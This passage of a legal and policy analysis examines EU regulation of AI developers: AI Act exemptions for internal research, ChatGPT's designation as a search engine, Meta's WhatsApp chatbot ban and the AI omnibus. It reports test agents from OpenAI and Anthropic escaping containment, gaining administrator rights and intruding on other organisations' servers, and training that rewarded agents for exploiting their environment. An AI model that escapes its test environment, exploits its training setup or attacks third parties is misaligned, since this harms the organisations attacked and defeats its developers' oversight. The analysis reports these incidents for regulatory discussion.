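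Küsters does not welcome the result. He calls the gap structural because developers run the most demanding tests before release, when they have the least experience of what a model can do.

The Act's text strongly supports the first two steps for a model that never reaches the market. It gives less support to the third for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are undoubtedly providers of other models. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not qualify, even if the agents attack real companies. At most, the limit suggests that lawmakers had in mind tests that stay inside the laboratory.

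Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads this exemption narrowly. The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, and Pistillo interprets the distinction by analogy with EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while work on scaling up production counts as product research. On this reading, a laboratory experiment on how models deceive people would be scientific research, but improving the next commercial model would not.

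A test in which agents reached 41 servers at another company was plainly not under control, so the comparison with chemicals law favours the Commission. But the GDPR also refers to scientific research, and under its recitals the term is broad enough to include privately funded research and technological development. The AI Act does not specify which law to follow, but chemicals law is probably the better guide because, like the AI Act, it deals with dangerous products.

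Even if Pistillo is right, OpenAI does not need the exemption for science, because Article 2(8) also exempts product research until the model reaches the market or enters service. The Commission therefore has to show that this exemption does not apply, or rely on a model that is already on the market or in service.

### The arguments for coverage

Lawmakers clearly expected some duties to begin before a model's release. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the word "development" would have little purpose if the Act ignored everything before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the 10^25 threshold also supports this reading, because a model usually crosses that threshold during training.

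OpenAI could reply that "development" refers to how a company builds a model that it later sells. On that reading, OpenAI must consider whether its training methods made the product dangerous, but has no obligations to the AI Office for a research model that stays in the laboratory. This reading is plausible, and the definition of a general-purpose model supports it. The reference to development is therefore good evidence that the Act applies before a model is released, but weaker evidence that it applies to models that are never released.

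The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and treat later versions by the same company as part of the same model, whether made before or after release. The Code, which both companies signed, asks for risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it goes on the market. If OpenAI's research model came from the same training run as a model it sells, the Commission could argue that the two are one model and that the exemption had already ended.

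The public does not know whether the research model shares such an origin. This would be a good subject for a request for information. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a court may distinguish early versions of a product from an experiment that branches off from it. Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: what a company must do before it releases a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model the company keeps for itself. The wording on the lifecycle mainly concerns the first.

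For models that a company keeps for itself, Pistillo relies on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. A recital adds that if a provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its daily work could therefore become subject to the Act.

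This argument is hard to apply to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI would have to use the system in the EU, and it is based in San Francisco. Pistillo also accepts that research and testing before a company uses a model internally arguably remain outside the Act. Because the breach happened during a test, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was already using the model for real work in Europe.

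### Models that were already on sale

The Commission's best argument is that some of the models were already on sale. Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model reaches the market, so a company cannot rely on it when testing a model it already sells, even if the test is purely internal.

| Model | Incident | Was it on the market? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Hugging Face, as the main model | No |
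| Sol | Hugging Face | OpenAI's flagship at the time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's three intrusions | A commercial model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One of Anthropic's three intrusions | With selected partners from 9 June; its twin Fable 5 went on general sale the same day |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One of Anthropic's three intrusions | No sign of a release |
| The agents on the wiki | DseWiki | OpenAI has not said which model they used |

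Sol's involvement weakens Küsters's account, which describes a single unreleased model. The duties in Article 55 do not depend on which model contributed more to an accident. OpenAI can point out that the research model contributed more than Sol, and that may affect the size of a fine.

Whether Anthropic can claim the exemption depends on the dates. Its earliest intrusion happened in April, two months before it released Mythos 5. If the Mythos 5 test took place before 9 June, Anthropic can claim the exemption, and the Commission would have to respond by citing its guidelines on the lifecycle. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale when it broke into another organisation, Anthropic has a weak argument about timing. It could still argue that the intrusion did not amount to a systemic risk in the EU, especially if all three organisations are outside the EU.

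The wiki case is the hardest to classify because OpenAI has not identified the model. Until it does, only OpenAI and perhaps the Commission can tell whether the exemption applies. OpenAI filed a report, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the exemption, but filing is not an admission that the law required a report.

The AI Office can also use an incident with an unreleased model as evidence about models already on sale. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If OpenAI trained Sol in a similar way, customers may have bought a model that tends to exploit its environment too, and the Office can ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment of Sol addressed this. If the systems over which the agents gained administrator rights held the weights of a model on sale, OpenAI may also have failed in its duty to keep that model secure, regardless of where the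 intruder came from.

This seems close to what the Commission has in mind. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The theory is fairly solid if it depends on duties towards models already on sale. But if it depends on internal research being regulated in its own right, the Commission has to overcome Article 2(8), which no court has yet interpreted.

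### The expected proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. By 6 December it had not opened them. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

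Both companies might also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that predates its power to fine, which began on 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face breach, the wiki posts and Anthropic's intrusions all date from before then. The Commission might reply that the companies were already breaking a binding law, since the duties, as Soares points out, had begun a year earlier. A case against OpenAI for reporting the wiki posts late would avoid much of this dispute. If OpenAI learned of the activity in July or August and waited until September to report it, at least part of the delay happened after the power to fine began.

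Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in August against devoting enforcement solely to cyberattacks and loss of control, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports. Models can also discriminate or violate privacy, and those harms rarely get as much press coverage. The AI Office has about 38 people in its safety team, so two investigations could easily take up most of its expertise. Still, setting the OpenAI and Anthropic cases aside would be strange, since the companies have admitted that their models broke into other organisations.

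The Commission could end the cases sooner by accepting binding commitments from the two companies, for example to disconnect test environments from the internet, monitor them continuously and report every escape within a fixed number of days. Other developers would still have no reporting deadline. They could also still invoke the research exemption, because a settlement would end the cases before a court could interpret it.

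## Platform and competition law: ChatGPT as a search engine, and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

On 31 August 2026, a week after the AI Office sent its first information requests, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under an older law, the DSA. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to get that status. In a separate competition case, OpenAI asked the Italian competition authority to keep ChatGPT on WhatsApp after Meta banned rival chatbots from the app.

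### Why the designation took ten months

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it under the DSA, which has a threshold of 45 million, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. Search Engine Journal reports that the average for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had 46.6 million.

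The delay therefore had little to do with user numbers. The law firm Slaughter and May points to a long debate over whether an AI assistant could be a search engine, since the DSA was drafted before such assistants became popular. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the debate predates the delay, because both the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the DSA's general duties since 2024. The Commission may also have wanted a decision that would hold up in court, since Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had both challenged their designations (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*).

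### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns related information "in any format". The Commission concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer questions by searching the web.

The wording favours the Commission. A person can ask ChatGPT a question, have it search the web and get a reply with links, and "any format" is broad enough to include a written paragraph. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that what a service does matters more than what its owner calls it.

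OpenAI would have a better argument that ChatGPT is not an "intermediary". An intermediary passes on or stores other people's content, but ChatGPT writes its own sentences, often from what the model learned in training, without looking at any website. A traditional search engine also selects and shortens other people's pages, so the difference is partly one of degree. The more ChatGPT rewrites its sources, the harder it is to call it an intermediary. The label might help OpenAI in some disputes, because the DSA protects intermediaries from some liability for other people's content, though that protection would hardly cover text that ChatGPT wrote itself.

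*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) discusses whether ChatGPT could also count as a platform. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. Reddit fits that definition well, but most ChatGPT conversations are private.

### Whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT

OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million covers people who used the search function, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. For example, a teenager who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may get an answwithout a web search. If the designation covered only search, OpenAI could leave such conversations out of its DSA risk assessment.

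Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they compare it with Snapchat's designation, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not its private messaging. They suggest that Article 34 could also cover the chat function, because it requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may include chat.

That argument seems strong. The same model writes both kinds of answer in the same window, and the software often determines automatically whether to search. A risk assessment that excluded answers written without a search would be difficult to carry out and would miss some of the most serious risks to children. But the Commission has not yet tested this reading against OpenAI's first assessment, and a court might prefer a narrower reading.

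### What OpenAI must do, and by when

The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, and CyberInsider gives the end of December. Both dates fit, since four months from 31 August ends at the turn of the year. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* give the end of November, which is only three months and must be wrong if the four-month period is right. In early December 2026, OpenAI still had a few weeks to comply.

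Its main new duties are:

- **Risk assessment.** Like X, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of its service every year, and before it adds a function likely to have a critical effect on them.
- **Independent audit.** Besides the yearly outside audit, OpenAI needs an internal compliance department that is independent of the rest of the business.
- **Researcher access.** Researchers whom the authorities have vetted can request data to study systemic risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
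- **Advertising register.** OpenAI must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

The risk assessment may be the hardest duty to manage. Slaughter and May notes that AI services change much faster than older platforms and that there is little guidance on assessing them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days after the designation. A new model can alter every answer ChatGPT gives, so if the duties had already applied, OpenAI would have had to decide whether replacing the model was a critical change.

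The vetted route will matter more to researchers studying ChatGPT than to those studying X, where anyone can read public posts. ChatGPT writes a separate answer for each user, so outsiders can collect much less. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that is using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask the same about ChatGPT, since the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests that companies must protect.

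The advertising register is well timed, because OpenAI had recently begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. The company says it labels them clearly and they do not influence the answers. The register will help outsiders see who advertises, but they would need other data to check whether advertising affects what ChatGPT recommends. The Commission has enforced such duties before. Its first fine on X covered three breaches, two of which concerned researcher access and the advertising archive.

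### Overlap with the AI Act

Burges Salmon warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other. The table compares the main duties and includes commitments from the Code of Practice.

| Subject | DSA, for ChatGPT | AI Act and Code, for OpenAI's most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Illegal content, harm to minors and mental health, elections, fundamental rights, public security | Large-scale harm, always including loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
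| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators before release, with exceptions |
| Researchers | Right to request data about the service | Free access to the model for a suitable number of researchers |
| Advertising | Public register | No specific duty |
| Theft of the model | No specific duty | Must protect the weights |

The overlap is largest for manipulation and public security, where OpenAI can use much of the same evidence for both. The DSA adds most on everyday harms to large numbers of people, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or favouring a few news publishers, which may not involve any of the Code's four compulsory risks. But someone who uses an OpenAI model through a programming interface to plan a cyberattack isn't using a search engine, so only the AI Act is likely to apply.

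The Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI, so the duplication should be easier to manage than it was for X over Grok. The Commission may designate other chatbots too. Many AI assistants can now search the web, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate services that reach the threshold.

### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

WhatsApp has an interface that lets companies connect software to the app, so an airline, for instance, can answer its customers there. AI companies used it to offer chatbots that people could message as contacts. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, launched this way in April 2023, and ChatGPT followed in December 2024. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025 and gave it a button that rival chatbots could not have.

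On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban AI providers from the WhatsApp interface if AI was the "primary" function they offered, which Meta would judge "in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, but general-purpose chatbots were not allowed. The ban applied to new chatbots immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

Italy's competition authority, which is separate from the Garante that had fined OpenAI over data protection, was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. In November it added the new terms to the case. OpenAI, Luzia's owner Elcano and The Interaction Company of California, maker of the assistant Poke, joined the proceedings and asked for urgent measures. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), Meta had to suspend the terms immediately so that its competitors could stay on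 WhatsApp. The authority announced the order on 24 December, three weeks before the ban would have applied to existing chatbots.

### Meta's defence

Meta called the Italian order "fundamentally flawed", according to Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025). The Italian Competition Authority's decision (2025) sets out both sides' arguments at length.

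Meta argued that chatbots do not need WhatsApp. Google's Gemini comes with Android phones, Microsoft's Copilot comes with Windows computers, and people in Italy were downloading the ChatGPT app 981,000 times a month. Several successful chatbots, including Gemini and Claude, had never been on WhatsApp. Meta also said that people can switch between chatbots with little or no effort or expense and that many use more than one.

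These facts show that the largest companies can do without WhatsApp, but they are weaker evidence about small ones. Poke works only inside messaging apps. Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024 and lost 50% to 60% of its monthly users. OpenAI said that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that very few downloaded the app when encouraged to. The complainants had an interest in making WhatsApp seem important, but Meta itself told investors in April 2025 that WhatsApp had the strongest use of Meta AI of all its apps, which makes it hard to argue that the channel is marginal.

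Meta's second argument was that the interface was meant for businesses talking to their customers, and that chatbots had caused interruptions even at low levels of use. OpenAI replied that it had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, that its messages were ordinary text, and that its own computers generated the replies. It had also offered to pay. The authority redacted part of Meta's evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the interruptions were. Meta said that the ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU. That made the ban look modest, but it is unclear why Meta could not have dealt with the strain by limiting or charging those few accounts.

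Charging chatbots would also have addressed Meta's concern about its business model. Meta charged them for conversations until November 2024, and Elcano said its monthly bill grew from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year. Meta then made replies to users free for all businesses, including those using AI. A shop may still pay for the marketing messages it sends, but a chatbot mostly answers people who write to it. Meta therefore had a reasonable commercial case for revising its prices, which it could have done without excluding its competitors.

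European law on refusing access has also become less favourable to companies in Meta's position. In many cases, a dominant company must share its own facilities only if a competitor cannot do business without them. In a case about Google's Android Auto, a system for using phone apps in cars, the Court of Justice applied a less demanding test to a platform developed "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that this describes WhatsApp's interface, which would mean Meta could lose even if rivals can do business without the interface.

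### From a ban to a fee, and the Commission's order

The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area except Italy, which it left to the Italian authority. In February it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal account of the suspected breach, and said it intended to impose interim measures.

On 4 March 2026 Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), she gave no further details. Without the figures, outsiders can do little to check this central claim.

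In April the Commission extended its case to Italy, which ended the Italian authority's power to continue its own investigation. The authority announced on 8 June that it had closed the investigation. The next day the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) bases the order on three preliminary findings: WhatsApp was probably dominant in consumer messaging, Meta had probably abused that position, and waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

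The Commission has used this power only once before under the current rules, which date from 2003, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests that an older case had made officials cautious. In 2001 they ordered the company IMS Health to license a data structure, and the EU's General Court suspended the order.

Italy adopted its order about ten weeks after Meta's change of terms, while the Commission took almost eight months. For nearly five of those months, rivals elsewhere in the EU had either no access or access at a price the Commission considered prohibitive. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* reports that a complainant made the same comparison. The Commission's order covers far more countries, but five months may be a very long time for a start-up that depends on WhatsApp.

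### Where the WhatsApp case stands

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, which represents the company. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so Meta has to comply unless the court intervenes.

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* says the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about necessity, technical pressure and the fee. The order lasts until the end of the investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

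Meta is right that OpenAI benefits from the order, but so do Luzia and Poke, which have fewer ways to reach users. Restoring the old terms for everyone was also simpler than deciding which rivals deserved help. The order does not address Meta AI's prominent position inside WhatsApp, the subject of the original Italian investigation. Rival chatbots can return as contacts, but users have to look for them, while Meta AI is already on the screen.

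AI developers usually want fewer obligations or more time from European regulators, but in the WhatsApp dispute some wanted regulators to act faster and impose more obligations on another developer. In December 2025 OpenAI was asking one Italian authority for urgent help while challenging another's €15 million fine in court. Ribera (2026) pointed out in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that half the complainants were American, which is a good answer to the charge that the Commission was simply protecting European companies.

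### AI services and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's law for "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important routes between businesses and consumers. It sets their duties in advance, whereas under ordinary competition law authorities have to prove abuse case by case. The Commission lists WhatsApp as a gatekeeper service. The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, but lawmakers wrote that rule for messages between people, so ordinary competition law was the more obvious tool for dealing with chatbot access.

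The DMA already affects AI products from gatekeeper companies. In June 2026 Apple blamed it for delaying the European launch of its Siri AI assistant, and the Commission rejected the accusation the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. The DMA requires Apple to let competitors' products work with its operating systems, which can add work before a launch but does not prohibit it.

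OpenAI is not a gatekeeper under the DMA, which has no separate category for generative AI. The DMA does cover search engines, which it defines in essentially the same way as the DSA, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the DSA decision means that designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper is no longer far-fetched. The DMA also covers "virtual assistants", software that responds to requests by giving access to other services, which could describe ChatGPT when it books a trip or buys something for a user.

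The test is harder to meet than the DSA's. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

1. It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
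3. It has reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

OpenAI easily meets the market value test, and ChatGPT search has far more than 45 million users. The third condition is probably the obstacle, because ChatGPT added web search fairly recently. The Commission can still designate a company that misses a threshold, but it must first investigate the market and show that the company is an important gateway with an entrenched position, or will soon have one.

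OpenAI's evidence from the WhatsApp case would help it resist designation as a gatekeeper, because it told the Italian authority that without WhatsApp it could not reach many of the people who used ChatGPT there. The Commission could cite Meta's evidence from the same case, which put the combined share of ChatGPT and Gemini at 98% of web traffic to AI chatbots. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a gatekeeper search engine, OpenAI would have six months to comply with duties that include offering rival search engines, on fair terms, data on what people search for and click on.

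## The AI omnibus and pressure from industry and Washington

With the AI omnibus, companies got some of the rules changed, whereas most disputes between AI developers and European regulators are about how a rule applies. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay the AI Act, but that November it proposed a delay. The amended Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on "high-risk" systems were due to start. Those rules cover AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and border control, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as lifts. The dates did not change for the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers.

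### The chief executives' letter

On 3 July 2025 the heads of companies including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in a letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, covering both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 signatories. The EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group led by the American venture-capital firm General Catalyst, published the letter and now lists 58.

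The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules. They had a fair point about timing on general-purpose models, because the duties were to begin on 2 August and the Code of Practice had not yet appeared. It came out a week later, leaving developers just over three weeks to study it. But only a few signatories, including Mistral and the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs, build such models. Most of the others, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour and the insurer Axa, mainly use AI or build it into their products, so they had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules.

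The American developers Alphabet and Meta were also among the companies that urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google also wanted a grace period for the Code. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), academics and campaign groups opposed any delay or reopening of the law.

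The Commission answered the executives the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He explained that the deadlines were written into the law.

### How a refusal became a delay

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the law. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explained that the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late and that many governments had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. Harmonised standards are technical documents that turn a legal requirement, such as "robustness", into something a company can test. Without them, a company has to guess what will satisfy an inspector.

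This explanation fits what companies had told the Commission. In a public consultation, AI developers most often named a lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle (62 replies), followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them (52). The figures come from a Commission staff paper that the Council of the EU published with the proposal.

It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. EU leaders had already asked for simpler rules, and the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects from chemicals to defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, so some form of AI omnibus was likely anyway. The executives got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on the dates for general-purpose models.

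Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". The new law is certainly weaker than the original Act on high-risk systems. But the European Parliament and Council also made several points stricter than the Commission had proposed:

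| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Rules start once standards or other guidance are ready, with a last possible date | Rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Training staff to understand AI | Governments encourage it, and companies have no general duty | Companies must support it but need not reach a set level |
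| Registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Dates unchanged | Dates unchanged |

They also added a ban on sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal. But they moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and into its own safety law, which benefited European manufacturers.

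Fixed dates are easier to plan for than dates that depend on a committee finishing its work, but the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner or are still unfinished.

### What frontier developers asked for and did not get

Some lobbyists were still trying to postpone the rules for general-purpose models in 2026. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked negotiators to pause the whole Act, including those rules, until at least August 2028. It also asked them to keep a clause, backed by the European Parliament, that would have made authorities weigh how enforcement affects competitiveness and innovation. The final law contains neither the pause nor the clause.

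A pause would have left the AI Office with no duties to enforce, and so with little basis for its information requests in August or its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents.

The paper had more success with the ban on sexual deepfakes. It favoured an exception for systems with effective safety measures, and the law includes one, although with a more detailed test than the paper suggested.

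The omnibus did make some smaller changes that affect frontier developers. The Act had allowed the Commission to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it in a formal legal act. The omnibus removes that power and leaves the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A recital adds that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, which supports the cautious reading of what OpenAI and Google gained by signing.

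Developers also gained a limited right to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. A company could, for instance, use data on ethnic origin to check whether its model gives worse medical advice to some groups. It may do so only if the use is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Businesses had asked for the looser standard of "necessary".

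The rule on marking AI-made content applies directly to products such as ChatGPT. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the rule as delayed until 2 December 2026, but the extra four months applied only to systems on the market before 2 August, and newer ones had to comply immediately.

### One supervisor for ChatGPT and Gemini

The original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising systems whose provider had also built the underlying model, according to Commission slides released by the Council of the EU. The omnibus makes this power exclusive, with some exceptions, and extends it to AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. It also adds systems whose model and product come from different companies in the same group, such as when one Google subsidiary trains Gemini and another runs the app.

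ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because OpenAI built the model and the Commission has designated the service a very large search engine. Google's AI summaries qualify as part of Google Search. National authorities still supervise how most customers use these products. For example, a German employer that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications answers to German authorities for that use.

OpenAI and Google gain from having one authority to deal with instead of as many as 27. Businesses had asked for this, and so had many governments, which were struggling to hire AI experts. The European Commission argued that it could also coordinate its work under the AI Act and the DSA. But the AI Office has different powers over systems from those it has over models, and some of them are stronger:

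| | Models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Searching offices | No such power | Can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff |
| Not answering a simple request | The Act allows a fine | No duty to answer until the Office issues a formal decision |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

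For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum daily penalty would be about €2.7 million. The Office can also make a company pay the full cost of an investigation into a breach. A search would cover OpenAI's office in Dublin but not its laboratories in San Francisco.

The difference in fines for misleading answers is hard to justify. OpenAI could face a maximum fine three times as high for misleading the Office about a model as for misleading it about ChatGPT, which runs on that model. The model and the product are also difficult to separate. If ChatGPT refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter in the product, so the company and the Office could disagree about which maximum applies.

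Commission staff expected the Office's new work to involve supervising at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more inside large platforms, and hundreds of small ones. They estimated that this would take 53 people, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. The other 38 would need new posts, and Soares says the Commission has proposed 38 additional staff for the Office. If these are the same posts, they will add little to the supervision of frontier models. Christoph had warned in May that the omnibus would worsen the Office's staffing problem. The law now requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure.

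### How much the changes save

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. These figures are often hard to compare with others from the same day, because the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole digital package and another €150 billion a year from digital "business wallets", which have little to do with AI law.

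Even the lower estimate is doubtful. Three quarters of it, about €223 million, comes from the plan to drop companies' duty to train their staff. Commission staff assumed that 222,750 companies would each save €1,000, a figure they chose after a small survey. But the Parliament and Council kept a softer version of the duty, so companies will probably save much less.

The delay to the high-risk rules accounts for another €68 million to €204 million. The staff started from an older estimate that the rules would cost providers €100 million to €500 million a year, plus €100 million for checks. They then asked companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early how much more they would pay without standards:

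- 20% expected an increase of more than 80%;
- 13% expected 50% to 80%;
- 27% expected 20% to 50%;
- the remaining 40% gave no figure.

The staff calculated an average increase of 34%, but the midpoints of these ranges give that result only if companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding those companies raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But companies that want a delay have a reason to give high figures, and the percentages suggest that no more than 30 companies answered the question, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

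The staff paper also appears to miscount the medium-sized companies that would benefit from simpler paperwork. It says 1,250, but its own assumptions give about 520.

None of these figures covers the cost of the duties on general-purpose models. The staff calculated the cost of some measures and said they had no reliable evidence for the cost of others. The figures also don't measure lost competitiveness, the executives' main complaint, and the executives' letter gives no estimate of it.

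Industry's argument depends little on the totals, though. A company that has to comply before standards exist may pay twice, first for its best guess and again if the standard requires something else. Google can afford that more easily than a small German software firm. This is a good reason to delay the high-risk rules but not the model rules, which do not rely on those standards and have had a Code since July 2025.

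### Whether the Commission only simplified the Act

The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. After the May deal, the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) said the changes would make the Act easier to apply "while maintaining its benefits" for safety and fundamental rights.

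This argument has some merit. The list of high-risk uses and most of the requirements for them are largely intact. People from every group that answered the Commission's call for evidence, including businesses, favored targeted changes rather than an overhaul. A rule may also protect people better if it takes effect a year later, with a working standard, than if it takes effect before anyone knows how to apply it.

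But the delay also affects the people the rules were meant to protect. Someone rejected by an unfair hiring tool in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act promised from August 2026. The Commission's own staff conceded that the new timetable could delay the benefits for fundamental rights, although they considered this proportionate. Some firms had already prepared for the original deadline, and campaign groups told the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

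The longer-lasting effect comes from the rule on existing products. A high-risk system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act had a similar rule, but the omnibus gives companies 16 more months to put such systems on sale, or 12 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years if its maker makes no significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements.

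The Commission's claim is more convincing for frontier models, where the omnibus kept the duties and dates. For high-risk systems, it mainly postponed the rules, so "simplification" is too favorable a description.

### Tariff threats, visa bans and the Google fine

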